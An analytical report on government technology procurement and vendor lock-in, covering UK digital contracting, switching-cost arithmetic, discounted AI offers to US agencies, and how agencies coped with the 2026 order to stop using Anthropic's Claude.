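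Those figures exclude companies that run a whole service and consultancies that staff a project. Public bodies spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. Less than a fifth paid for permanent staff, while 55% went to contractors, managed service providers and consultants.

DSIT's review gives some support to critics of *The Big Con*, because it suggests that government's own hiring constraints pushed it towards contractors. Headcount limits made it easier for managers to hire a contractor than a cheaper employee, and managers could often pay suppliers from capital budgets, which were easier to get than money for salaries. About half of recruitment campaigns for digital roles failed in 2024, and a technical architect in government earned about £30,000 less than one in the private sector. But the review also found that using temporary staff made it harder to retain institutional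 knowledge, so Mazzucato and Collington may be right that the state lost knowledge, even where they overstate the consultants' part in causing the loss.

The government intends to replace 7,000 contractors and consultants with civil servants, which it says could save up to £500 million a year. Ian Murray, the DSIT minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that digital staff had grown from 4.9% to 5.2% of the civil service in six months, or 5.7% with cyber and some other roles added, according to Parallel Parliament. If growth continued at that rate, the share would be just under 9% at the end of 2030, short of the 10% target. Mian (2026), DSIT's permanent secretary, told the Public Accounts Committee in July that the government would also track its reliance on temporary workers, but that it had no clear forecasts of how many AI specialists it would need.

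Outsiders may struggle to check whether spending is shifting from suppliers to staff. In October 2026, the government said its financial systems did not allow it to publish each department's annual spending on digital transformation, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

### How far the comparison with AI training holds

Vendors can fairly object when people compare their AI courses to the Aspire contract. The Inland Revenue's contract with EDS moved people and their knowledge out of government, and Canada eliminated pay advisers' posts. Civil servants who take a Google course stay in their jobs and should know more afterwards. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, an official who has built one AI agent should also understand the next company's product more quickly.

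However, the benefit depends on what a department already knows. At the time of DSIT's review, the environment department, Defra, had no standing team for AI and data science. It had to outsource AI development and struggled to use the results. A few newly certified officials would have had no experienced colleagues there, whereas at GDS they would join engineers who already run an AI service. Training alone may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak departments. The government's Get Tech Certified campaign attracted 10,000 learners but led to only 1,132 certifications in its first three months (Beyond the Vote, 2026), so any one department probably has few newly qualified specialists.

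In September 2015, before the 228 transferred, HMRC's own IT group employed around 1,400 people but still lacked many of the skills it needed. Suppliers had designed the systems for years, so HMRC's staff had little practice designing them. A department could end up in the same position if every official learned to use an AI assistant while the vendor made all the design decisions behind it. Officials' weekly work will affect their knowledge much more than a one-off course.

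Officials might also lose skills because AI does part of their work. Planning officers still check the drafts that Extract produces from old maps, and most of them learned to read those maps before the tool existed. An officer who joins in 2030 may only ever have corrected Extract's drafts. She would then be worse at spotting errors in them, unless her council had first made her digitise some maps by hand.

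Phoenix is the closer comparison if a government cuts staff because it expects AI to make the rest more productive. A benefits office might train its caseworkers to use an AI assistant, assume each will handle twice as many claims, and lay off a third of them. It could avoid Canada's mistake by first measuring how many claims the trained staff can handle correctly, but it would have to wait for the savings, which the Phoenix executives were unwilling to do.

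HMRC could recover knowledge by hiring its supplier's staff. But no department ever employed the team that trains Gemini or Claude, or could take it over, so the state has no earlier capability to restore. It can still keep or lose the knowledge of how a model fits into a public service. Replacing an AI model may be much quicker than replacing the 650 tax systems that Aspire covered, if officials have designed the surrounding software themselves, as GDS did with Chat.

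Kettl's advice applies to AI with little change, although a buyer will find it harder to tell whether it got what it paid for. When Aspire's systems failed, HMRC's staff could not work, and HMRC could count the lost minutes. A chatbot that gives a claimant the wrong rule keeps running, and its answer looks the same as a correct one, so an agency has to test for such errors.

HMRC's renegotiations of 2007 to 2009 are also relevant to officials considering a discounted AI product. To get savings it needed immediately, HMRC gave up rights that it would not miss until it wanted to leave the contract. By 2012 it was negotiating to get some of them back.

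## Do free and discounted offers lead to lock-in?

HMRC gave up contractual rights in exchange for savings, whereas a department that accepts a nearly free AI product gives up very few and can formally stop using it at any time. Leaving becomes expensive only after staff have learned the product and built their daily work around it, and by then the introductory price has often expired.

### What leaving costs

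A simple formula gives the switching cost, S:

S = N·h·(1 − t)·w + R

N is the number of staff who use the tool, h the hours each would need to learn a replacement from scratch, and w their hourly wage. The variable t is the share of their existing skill that carries over to the replacement, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R is the cost of rebuilding workflows, including saved instructions, templates and connections to other software.

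A hypothetical department has 10,000 staff, each paid £30 an hour. Switching to a new AI assistant would mean rebuilding workflows, at a cost of £1.2 million, and retraining each person for up to six hours. If none of their skill with the current assistant carries over, retraining takes 60,000 hours, worth £1.8 million, and the switching cost S is £3.0 million. If half carries over, retraining costs £0.9 million and S falls to £2.1 million.

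Suppose a rival offers an equally good assistant for the next three years. Moving would save the department money only if the rival's lower price made up for the £3.0 million cost of switching, which is £300 per member of staff, or £100 a year. The existing supplier can therefore charge up to about £100 more per head each year than the rival and still keep the customer. If half the skill carries over, the limit is about £70. The £30 difference adds up to £900,000 across the department over three years, so it matters whether a course teaches general skills or how to use one company's product.

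Free lessons from the rival would not reduce the £1.8 million, because that is the cost of the staff's own time. The formula also leaves out costs such as weeks of slower work, running two systems at once, and the risk that the new one fails. A rival can offset some of the cost by paying for part of the move, as Google does with its $45 million for partner firms.

When a department switches AI assistants, rebuilding may cost more than retraining. Most assistants take a typed request and return text, so an official who can write a clear request and check the answer has learned most of what she needs for a competitor's product. If 80% of the skill carries over, retraining costs the invented department only £360,000, and rebuilding makes up more than three quarters of the total. The rebuilding cost, R, also tends to grow as staff automate more of their work. If it doubled to £2.4 million in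 two years, the department would face a total cost of £3.3 million even with half the skill carrying over, more than it would have faced at the start with no transferable skill.

Economists have long studied suppliers that charge little at first and more later. A 2007 survey of the research by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer described a pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs, in which firms compete hard for customers they expect to overcharge afterwards. A supplier that expects to collect an extra £3.0 million can afford to give away nearly that much in licences and training, so the early discount may offset what the customer later overpays. But a public body breaks even only if several suppliers compete for its business at the start, and the officials who benefit from the discount may have moved on before their successors have to pay the higher prices.

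### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft's 2021 offer to US agencies is the best-documented case of a free product becoming a paid one. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed it in 2024 with the help of eight former Microsoft employees.

Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies in an attack known as SolarWinds, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft responded by offering federal customers a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies took it than the company had hoped. In the summer of 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised President Biden $150 million in technical services. Agencies could now get the security features of Microsoft's most expensive licence, the G5, free for up to a year, and Microsoft's consultants would install them. The G5 retailed for nearly 60% more than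 the G3 licence many agencies had. Officials had resisted it for years because they already bought similar tools from other companies.

The consultants worked at desks inside the agencies, set up the products and trained employees to use them. Former salespeople said this made the upgrades "sticky". Sales staff also advised agencies to cancel rival security products, which the G5 had made redundant. Canceling them saved money immediately. Microsoft had covered the cost of moving to its products, but an agency that later wanted to leave would have to buy and install the rival products again.

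According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, started paying for the G5 when it renewed in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too.

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, said the company's only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration. He said agencies had no obligation to buy the licences afterwards, were free to use other suppliers, and kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors and needed the upgrade for its cybersecurity, but would not name the vendors.

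Some of that defence is persuasive. Biden had ordered agencies in May 2021 to strengthen their cybersecurity, so many would probably have bought better security anyway, and ProPublica did not compare agencies that accepted the offer with those that refused it. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously. One who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for Trellix, a competitor that lost federal business after the offer.

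The comparison with Advanced Audit is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft offered it and G5 to the same customers in the same year, both free for a limited time, and only the G5 offer came with people to install the product and teach it. G5 also did more and had the White House's backing, so installation may not account for the whole difference. Even so, Microsoft's salespeople thought the consultants were crucial. Sondhi said that customers don't use a product merely because it is free, since installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance.

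American law generally forbids contractors to give the government gifts and requires agencies to award contracts competitively. Microsoft relied on written agreements that it would not charge for the consultants, and treated the upgrades as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, compared this to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet of cars for a year in the hope of selling them. He thought any contracting officer would refuse the cars, but knew of no case where anyone had applied the gift rule this way.

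### Palantir's contracts with the NHS

Palantir charged even less when, in March 2020, it agreed to supply NHS England with Foundry, its data-analysis software, for £1 for three months so that officials could combine information about the pandemic. That December NHS England signed a two-year contract with Palantir worth about £23 million without an open competition. The news site openDemocracy went to court over the contract, and the government agreed not to extend Palantir's work beyond the pandemic without consulting the public.

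NHS England then held a competition for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform, which connects data from hospitals and regional health bodies. In June 2023, before it announced a winner, it gave Palantir a further contract of about £25 million to keep the existing systems running and move them to the new platform. In November it chose a group led by Palantir, with Accenture and PwC among its partners, for a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years.

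The jump from £1 to £330 million does not prove lock-in, because the two contracts were for very different things. The later one covers many more organisations and averages about £47 million a year, roughly four times the annual cost of the two-year pandemic contract. Other companies also bid for it, and Palantir may have won because its product was better.

An open competition doesn't remove an existing supplier's advantage, though. By 2023 NHS staff had been using Foundry for three years, and Palantir had been working with NHS data for just as long. A rival would have needed to be good enough or cheap enough to make up for the cost and risk of switching. Nobody outside the process can tell how much this affected the scoring. Leaving will also cost more by the end of the contract, because hospitals would have to rebuild on another platform whatever they had made with Foundry's own tools.

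### Cloud services and the customers who stay

AI vendors now stress that government customers pay only for what they use and have no minimum commitment. Cloud companies have sold computing power on those terms since the 2000s, so their record is a good test of whether such terms prevent lock-in.

In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, finished an investigation of the cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed supplier in a year. Public sector spending is at least as concentrated. More than half of what the public sector spent with major technology suppliers in 2023/24 went to hyperscalers or their resellers.

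The CMA also found obstacles to switching, so a low rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean that customers are content. Programs written for one company's cloud often need rewriting for another's. Companies charged customers for moving data out. Microsoft also made it more expensive to run some of its software on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on its own, so customers who wanted to keep Microsoft's products had a reason to rent its computers as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had dropped the data charge in 2024 for customers who left altogether, but those customers might still have to rewrite their programs.

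The CMA did not find that discounts in return for promised spending harmed competition. Its inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, that status would let the CMA set rules for each company, for instance on data charges or on making its services work with competitors'.

A large customer like HMRC may have little choice of supplier. After spending most of a decade regaining control of Aspire, it awarded Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth £472 million. Few companies could take on such a large job, and those that could may have had good reasons not to bid. But HMRC had no rival offer to compare with Amazon's price, and it will have one in the 2030s only if another company is willing to compete against a supplier with ten years' experience of the tax system's computers.

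### From $1 to paying for use

The US government's AI discounts come from OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one price for all federal agencies. GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the main federal purchasing catalogue in August 2025, as FedScoop reported, and nearly free offers followed.

OpenAI charged $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025). The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that this replaced a contracted price of $191 per user a year. A department with 60,000 employees would have paid almost $11.5 million a year at the earlier price.

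Sources differ on the price of Anthropic's offer. GSA (2025) advertised Claude to all three branches of government "for Just $1" without giving a unit in the headline, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the price as $1 per agency. A year later, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gave it as $1 per user. The department of 60,000 would have paid $1 at the per-agency price and $60,000 at the per-user price. Both are so far below the normal price that the cost would hardly have affected anyone's decision.

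The introductory offers began to run out in autumn 2026.

| Product | Introductory federal price | Federal price in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | No licence fee, 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency or per user | 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Still $0.47 per agency, until 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI's new terms took effect on 1 October, and Anthropic's old offer ended on 31 October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) extends the 40% discount to state, local and tribal governments. Google has postponed its change of terms twice, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

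If each of the department's 60,000 employees used ChatGPT enough to cost $20 a month at the standard price, the department would now pay $7.2 million a year instead of $1. Claude use with the same standard price would cost $8.6 million. Real bills will vary widely because some staff barely use the tools and others run agents all day. Neither GSA nor the companies appear to have published what any agency pays.

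Agencies may struggle to predict their own bills. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Wilkinson (2026) writes that agencies were already contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" when the new deals arrived. She cites the research firm Gartner, which finds usage-based charges hard to forecast because vendors do not explain clearly how they measure usage. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. OpenAI has promised its government customers usage estimates and spending controls, which should help limit surprise charges within a budget year.

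GSA says that OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. Agencies would not have bought so much at full price, so the real saving is probably smaller. The figure is more useful as a rough measure of how much revenue the companies were willing to give up to get their products into use.

A government-wide price protects the agencies that depend most on a product. OpenAI has to offer the health department the same 50% discount as an agency that has never used ChatGPT, so it cannot charge more to the customer least able to leave. This protection ends on 31 December 2028, when GSA will have to negotiate again for agencies that have built two more years of work on these products.

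California has made similar deals for its state and local governments. The first, made with Anthropic in June 2026, covers cities and counties as well as state departments (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). State departments get Claude at half price (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026), a bigger discount than the 40% Anthropic later gave federal agencies.

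OpenAI's December agreement with California repeated the prices it had offered every state in September, so California mainly gained a simpler way to order. The agreement sets no minimum number of users or level of spending (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's deal. A Californian county can now choose between two competitors on similar terms, which gives it more bargaining power than a deal with one company would.

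### Did anyone leave when the price rose?

No federal agency appears to have announced that it was dropping ChatGPT or Claude because of the new prices. But by early December the prices had applied for at most two months, too little time for a large agency to replace a tool its whole workforce used.

The clearest sign of dependence came before Anthropic's offer expired. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given its workforce Claude in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, it published a notice that it intended to pay Anthropic to continue the service, without holding an open competition for the contract (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS said only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications, and administrative controls.

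ChatGPT and Gemini also do most of those things. But the notice defined the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which only Anthropic can provide. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who proposed the test for usage logs, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission that HHS depended on Claude. If switching was too difficult or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated poorly despite all the warnings.

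HHS knew from the start that the $1 price was temporary, and it had ten months after the rollout to hold a competition. It could reasonably defend the award as limited and temporary, since it plans to hold a competition and sign agreements with several AI companies, and cutting off its whole workforce in the meantime would be wasteful. Still, it would have been in a much better position by October if it had asked in January what moving its staff to another assistant would cost.

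One part of HHS, the Food and Drug Administration, did change supplier. It began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The move is therefore evidence that an agency can switch when ordered to, but not that a higher price would persuade it to.

Anthropic reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude and that use by federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Nearly all of that growth happened while federal agencies were paying almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how much they would be willing to pay.

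California State University is a small example of a customer that paid from the beginning. Its first contract with OpenAI cost about $17 million for 18 months and covered 500,000 users, or roughly $23 per user a year. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that the university renewed for three years at $13 million a year and may cancel each year if it gives notice. The new contract covers 675,000 users, so the price per user fell to about $19 a year, although the annual bill rose.

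### Reasons to expect less lock-in with AI

The price of AI has fallen faster than that of earlier government technology. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, dropped from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. A supplier that raised its prices in such a market would soon stand out. But agencies also use the tools more as they get cheaper, and an agency whose use grows 20-fold will pay more unless the price per unit falls by at least 95%.

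Falling prices don't rule out lock-in either. If the invented department's supplier cut its price by £50 a head while a rival cut its own by £150, the department would still be overpaying. Officials who compared this year's bill only with last year's would not notice.

Competition between vendors is a stronger reason for optimism. GSA's catalogue lists three leading vendors, so an agency that wants to switch can often place an order without starting a full procurement. Until the end of February, an agency unhappy with the price of ChatGPT can try Gemini for 47 cents. Discounts can therefore also make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Microsoft's security customers had alternatives too, but they had cancelled many of them on Microsoft's advice. An agency can avoid that mistake by keeping a second AI assistant in use.

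Paying by usage also makes it easier to leave a vendor gradually. An agency can send a tenth of its work to another model for a month and compare the results, without buying a second licence for everyone. This only helps if someone in the agency can move the work. GDS could do it with Chat because its engineers had designed the software to let them switch models. An office whose staff have built forty automated steps inside one vendor's product would have to rebuild some of them first, and would probably need the vendor's help to find out how they worked.

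Some discounts may also be good value. If an agency used Claude for a year at $1, found it of little use and stopped, it lost only its staff's time. GSA said it started OneGov so that agencies could try new technology before committing to a long procurement, and the programme would have worked as intended for that agency.

Google's offer is due to end on 28 February 2027. If agencies that have used Gemini for 47 cents then switch to a rival, or keep it only after comparing prices, the introductory offers will have done less harm than Microsoft's did. If several agencies publish notices like the one from HHS, GSA will have much less bargaining power when it negotiates with OpenAI in 2028.

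## What happened when US agencies had to give up Claude?

In February 2026, President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at short notice. Some had adopted its Claude models only a few months earlier. A few teams moved to OpenAI or Google within days, while others lost work they could not get back.

### The order and the court cases

The dispute began with the Defense Department, which had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on using AI for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after talks broke down, Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He gave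 agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The department's formal letters, dated 3 March, applied the label to all of Anthropic's products and affiliates, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The letters relied on two laws, one about the military's national security systems and the other about federal purchasing in general. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court on 9 March.

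The government argued that a private company should not dictate how the military operates, and that the military could not depend on a tool whose maker might restrict its use. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and that Congress had meant the law for foreign adversaries, not for an American company that was open about its terms.

The two courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the President's order and one of the two designations on 26 March, then ruled on 27 August that the government had acted unlawfully. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), she found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given the company no proper notice and ignored its own procedures. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor and rejected Anthropic's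 claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had grounds to doubt whether the military could rely on Claude, given the limits built into the model and the unsettled contract, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

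Both rulings were then in force, so the Pentagon's label stayed in place but civilian agencies could keep buying Claude. A month later, the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed to its new discount deal with Anthropic.

### What staff lost and how quickly

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was one of the first agencies to act. Less than an hour after Trump posted his order on social media, its deputy chief AI officer told colleagues that HHS would disable Claude, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their conversations and coding projects. An anonymous HHS leader told The Hill that "there was no spin-down time" and that many people lost their work. Some staff may have had slightly longer, because NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s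 Claude* quotes an email sent the following Monday that set the cut-off for that day.

Much of this loss came from how quickly HHS acted. NASA read the same order as giving it six months. If HHS had given its staff even one week, they could have copied what they needed and finished or moved their projects. The HHS leader accepted that equivalent tools existed and complained mainly about the speed.

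FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and The Hill's report describe very different responses across government.

| Agency | How staff used Claude | Response to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote software with it | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested xAI's Grok |
| State Department | One of several models behind StateChat, an internal chatbot | Began removing Claude and kept the other models |
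| HHS | Chat, drafting and coding across the department | Shut it off and sent staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS | Analysis and drafting through Elsa, its own AI tool | Ran Claude and Gemini side by side, then moved to Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafting, in a trial | Stopped almost at once |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Planned to finish within six months |
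| Energy Department | Research at national laboratories | Was still reviewing its uses in mid-March |

Treasury had the easiest exit. Its spokesman said the move "has proceeded easily", though only days had passed and his boss, Scott Bessent, had publicly backed the order. The claim is still believable because programs written with Claude's help are ordinary code, which an engineer can open right away in a competitor's tool. In terms of the switching-cost formula, Treasury had few people to retrain and little to rebuild.

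The State Department had built StateChat on several models, so thousands of staff could keep using it for summaries and translation. A source who knew the system told FedScoop that the order had shown this design was right. It was less clear whether NASA had a replacement ready for its two chatbots, both designed around one older Claude model.

Nearly three weeks after the order, several other agencies had received no formal instructions beyond Trump's post. An AI adviser at one civilian agency told The Hill that managers had told staff to stop using Anthropic's products and promised to "get back" to them with details. Nobody there knew whether a contractor could still use Claude for its own internal work.

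Some agencies may not have known how much they depended on Anthropic. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 lists of AI uses published by 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Treasury's list did not, although the department had 100 Claude users. The Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that it used Claude to review possible cyberattacks, but it reached the model through an Andesite AI product that ran on Amazon's cloud. An agency that bought such a product without asking which model it used could lose the service despite never having signed anything with Anthropic.

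On the Monday after it shut off Claude, HHS asked its divisions' technology chiefs to find out which of their systems depended on Anthropic and what might replace it.

### Why people take longer to move than software

Changing the model behind a program can be quick. The program sends text to a model and gets text back, so an engineer may only need to change which model it calls. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's classified networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). It is harder to replace what staff have built and learned around the old model.

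An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training its reviewers, who assess new medicines, to write prompts. The employee feared that losing Claude would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". That was one anonymous person's prediction, made before the change was complete. It combines the loss of training with the loss of a model that the employee thought was much better than Gemini at analysing scientific studies. A reviewer who has learned to give a model the whole study, state the question precisely and ask for page references can do the same with Gemini. She would have to relearn what she knew about Claude specifically, such as how long a document it could handle before its answers got worse.

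Customised workflows take longer to move to a new model because staff can't rely on habits they already have. The law firm Taft warned in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* that agencies and their contractors would have to rework internal tools, data pipelines and prompts for other models. Suppose an office has a program that uses Claude to extract the dose, sample size and side effects from each study and sends them to a database. A new model might extract the same facts correctly but add an opening sentence, and the database would reject every record. An engineer could fix that in an hour, but an office with 200 such programs, some written by staff who have left, would need months to find and fix them all.

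Security approval also takes time, and the delay matters far more in some places than in others. HHS staff could switch to ChatGPT the same day because the department had already approved it and rolled it out a couple of months before Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to be in use. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it, but its models still had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

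Kahn also expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the first weeks with a new model. People who use one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong and check those places, so staff would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. For example, a reviewer might know that her old assistant often dropped the footnotes from tables. The new one keeps the footnotes but sometimes swaps the treatment and placebo columns. She checks the footnotes and approves a summary that reports the drug's effect backwards.

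Gemini was already available in Elsa, and a notice on an internal FDA website encouraged staff to start trying it while Claude still worked. This overlap should reduce the risk, because reviewers could give both models the same study and see where the answers differed. HHS staff who had used Claude directly had no such overlap, though they belonged to the same department and faced the same order.

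### Which expertise carried over

Staff mostly kept their skill with AI assistants after the change, at least for ordinary office tasks. HHS could tell thousands of people to use ChatGPT or Gemini without sending them on another course, and no agency reported that staff could not use the new assistants. The FDA employee's complaint suggests that specialists lost more. Scientific American also expected "power users" to suffer most, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best. These are often the people a vendor's advanced courses aim to produce.

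Officials' skill at building and running systems carried over well where they had designed the software themselves. State's staff had already decided not to build their chatbot around a single model, and Treasury's engineers still knew their own code. A team that had only configured a vendor's finished product would have had less knowledge to carry over.

GSA had made deals with several AI companies, so HHS had two other assistants available. But HHS seems to have had no arrangement for returning employees' work to them when access to Claude ended, although it could have asked for one before it gave Claude to the whole department. Agencies also had not always recorded which model was in the products they bought.

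Judging whether a system works was the skill that depended most on what an agency had written down. What an official had learned from experience about Claude's mistakes lost most of its value when the agency gave up Claude, but a set of test questions with correct answers would have kept all of its value. The agency could have used it to compare replacements in an afternoon. None of the agencies in these reports mentioned using one, which is relevant to whether officials can oversee AI at all.

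### An interrupted removal

Judge Lin's March injunction ended the test for most civilian agencies before they had finished giving up Claude. On 3 April, GSA restored Anthropic to its purchasing catalogue, five weeks after removing it, and said it would offer Claude again in its own chatbot (GSA, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

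HHS changed its position more than any other agency. In early March it told staff that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. In October it justified its award to Anthropic by saying that only Claude would do. Part of the explanation may be that ChatGPT and Gemini were good enough for occasional questions, while some teams had rebuilt their work around Claude since the spring. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, was less charitable, telling Alder that the department's reasoning amounted to "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going".

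Agencies would probably find a second removal harder. Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government, its product for public bodies, rose about eightfold between February and late October. That growth may be overstated if Anthropic counted the February users after HHS had cut off its staff. Anthropic is also starting a programme to help agencies use Claude, which should make it more useful to them and leave them with more to rebuild if they stopped using it.

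Nobody has published what the removal cost. Contract values are a poor guide because they leave out staff time. The State Department's consular bureau had bought $18,960 worth of Anthropic's services in February, but that figure excludes the hours its staff had spent learning and setting up the product. Franklin Turner, a lawyer at McCarter & English, told The Hill that agencies might also have to end contracts with subcontractors that used Claude and find new ones, at a cost nobody had included in the original bids. Chris Griesedieck, a lawyer at Venable, expected contractors to agree to changes but claim compensation from the government.

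Even a full account of the losses would be hard to apply to an ordinary change of supplier. An agency that leaves because of price can choose the date, run both products for a while and export its files first. In that respect, HHS's losses exaggerate what agencies would normally lose by switching. Other features of the episode make leaving look easier than it would normally be. HHS had given Claude to its whole workforce less than three months earlier, and most agencies went without it for only a few weeks. Staff who expected the courts to reverse the order also had little reason to learn the replacement properly.

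Agencies had to drop Claude for political reasons. It had not failed or become more expensive, and they had no chance to compare it with its rivals first. The episode is therefore good evidence that some agencies can replace a chatbot or a coding tool in days if they have an approved alternative, but it gives almost no evidence about whether an agency would choose to leave if the price rose.

### The June cut-off

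In June 2026 Washington restricted Anthropic again. The Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The government was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

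American agencies were affected as well as foreign ones. Parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Mythos 5 that month, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). They had evidently been using it despite the Pentagon's label. Anthropic and the administration then agreed on safeguards, the government lifted the controls, and the company restored access on 1 July, according to Edwards's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

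Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two University of Surrey academics, stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Their contracts gave them no remedy. Services running on older Claude models had no reason to stop, because the order covered only the two newest. But the State Department's solution, a chatbot that can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, would not have been enough for a foreign government. It protects against a dispute with one company, but not against a US government decision that covers all three. Restrictions on OpenAI's latest models soon followed.

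### What Britain would do without American models

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew that conclusion on 7 July. In a report on science diplomacy, it wrote that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, and pointed to the limits on Anthropic's and then OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could lose access "at the whim" of its partners. The committee wanted the government to decide which technologies it must own and where access through a partner is enough.

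The UK government has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million programme for British AI companies. Both may help in the long run, but British-owned chips do not give officials the right to run Claude or Gemini on them.

A freedom of information request reported by Computer Weekly in November 2026 found that ten of eleven AI tools in the Cabinet Office run on models from American companies. Officials withheld the continuity plans, which should set out how work would continue if a model became unavailable. They may have had a good reason, since a detailed plan could show an attacker which services are weakest. But nobody outside government can check whether staff have ever tested the plans. The Cabinet Office could publish the date of its last rehearsal and how long each tool was out of action without revealing much to an attacker.

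Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country could solve the problem by training its own leading model. They estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times a year. They propose a mixture of cheaper protections, including guarantees of access that governments negotiate with each other. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind, which promises scientists priority access to its tools, is not such a guarantee, because DeepMind signed it and cannot waive an American export order.

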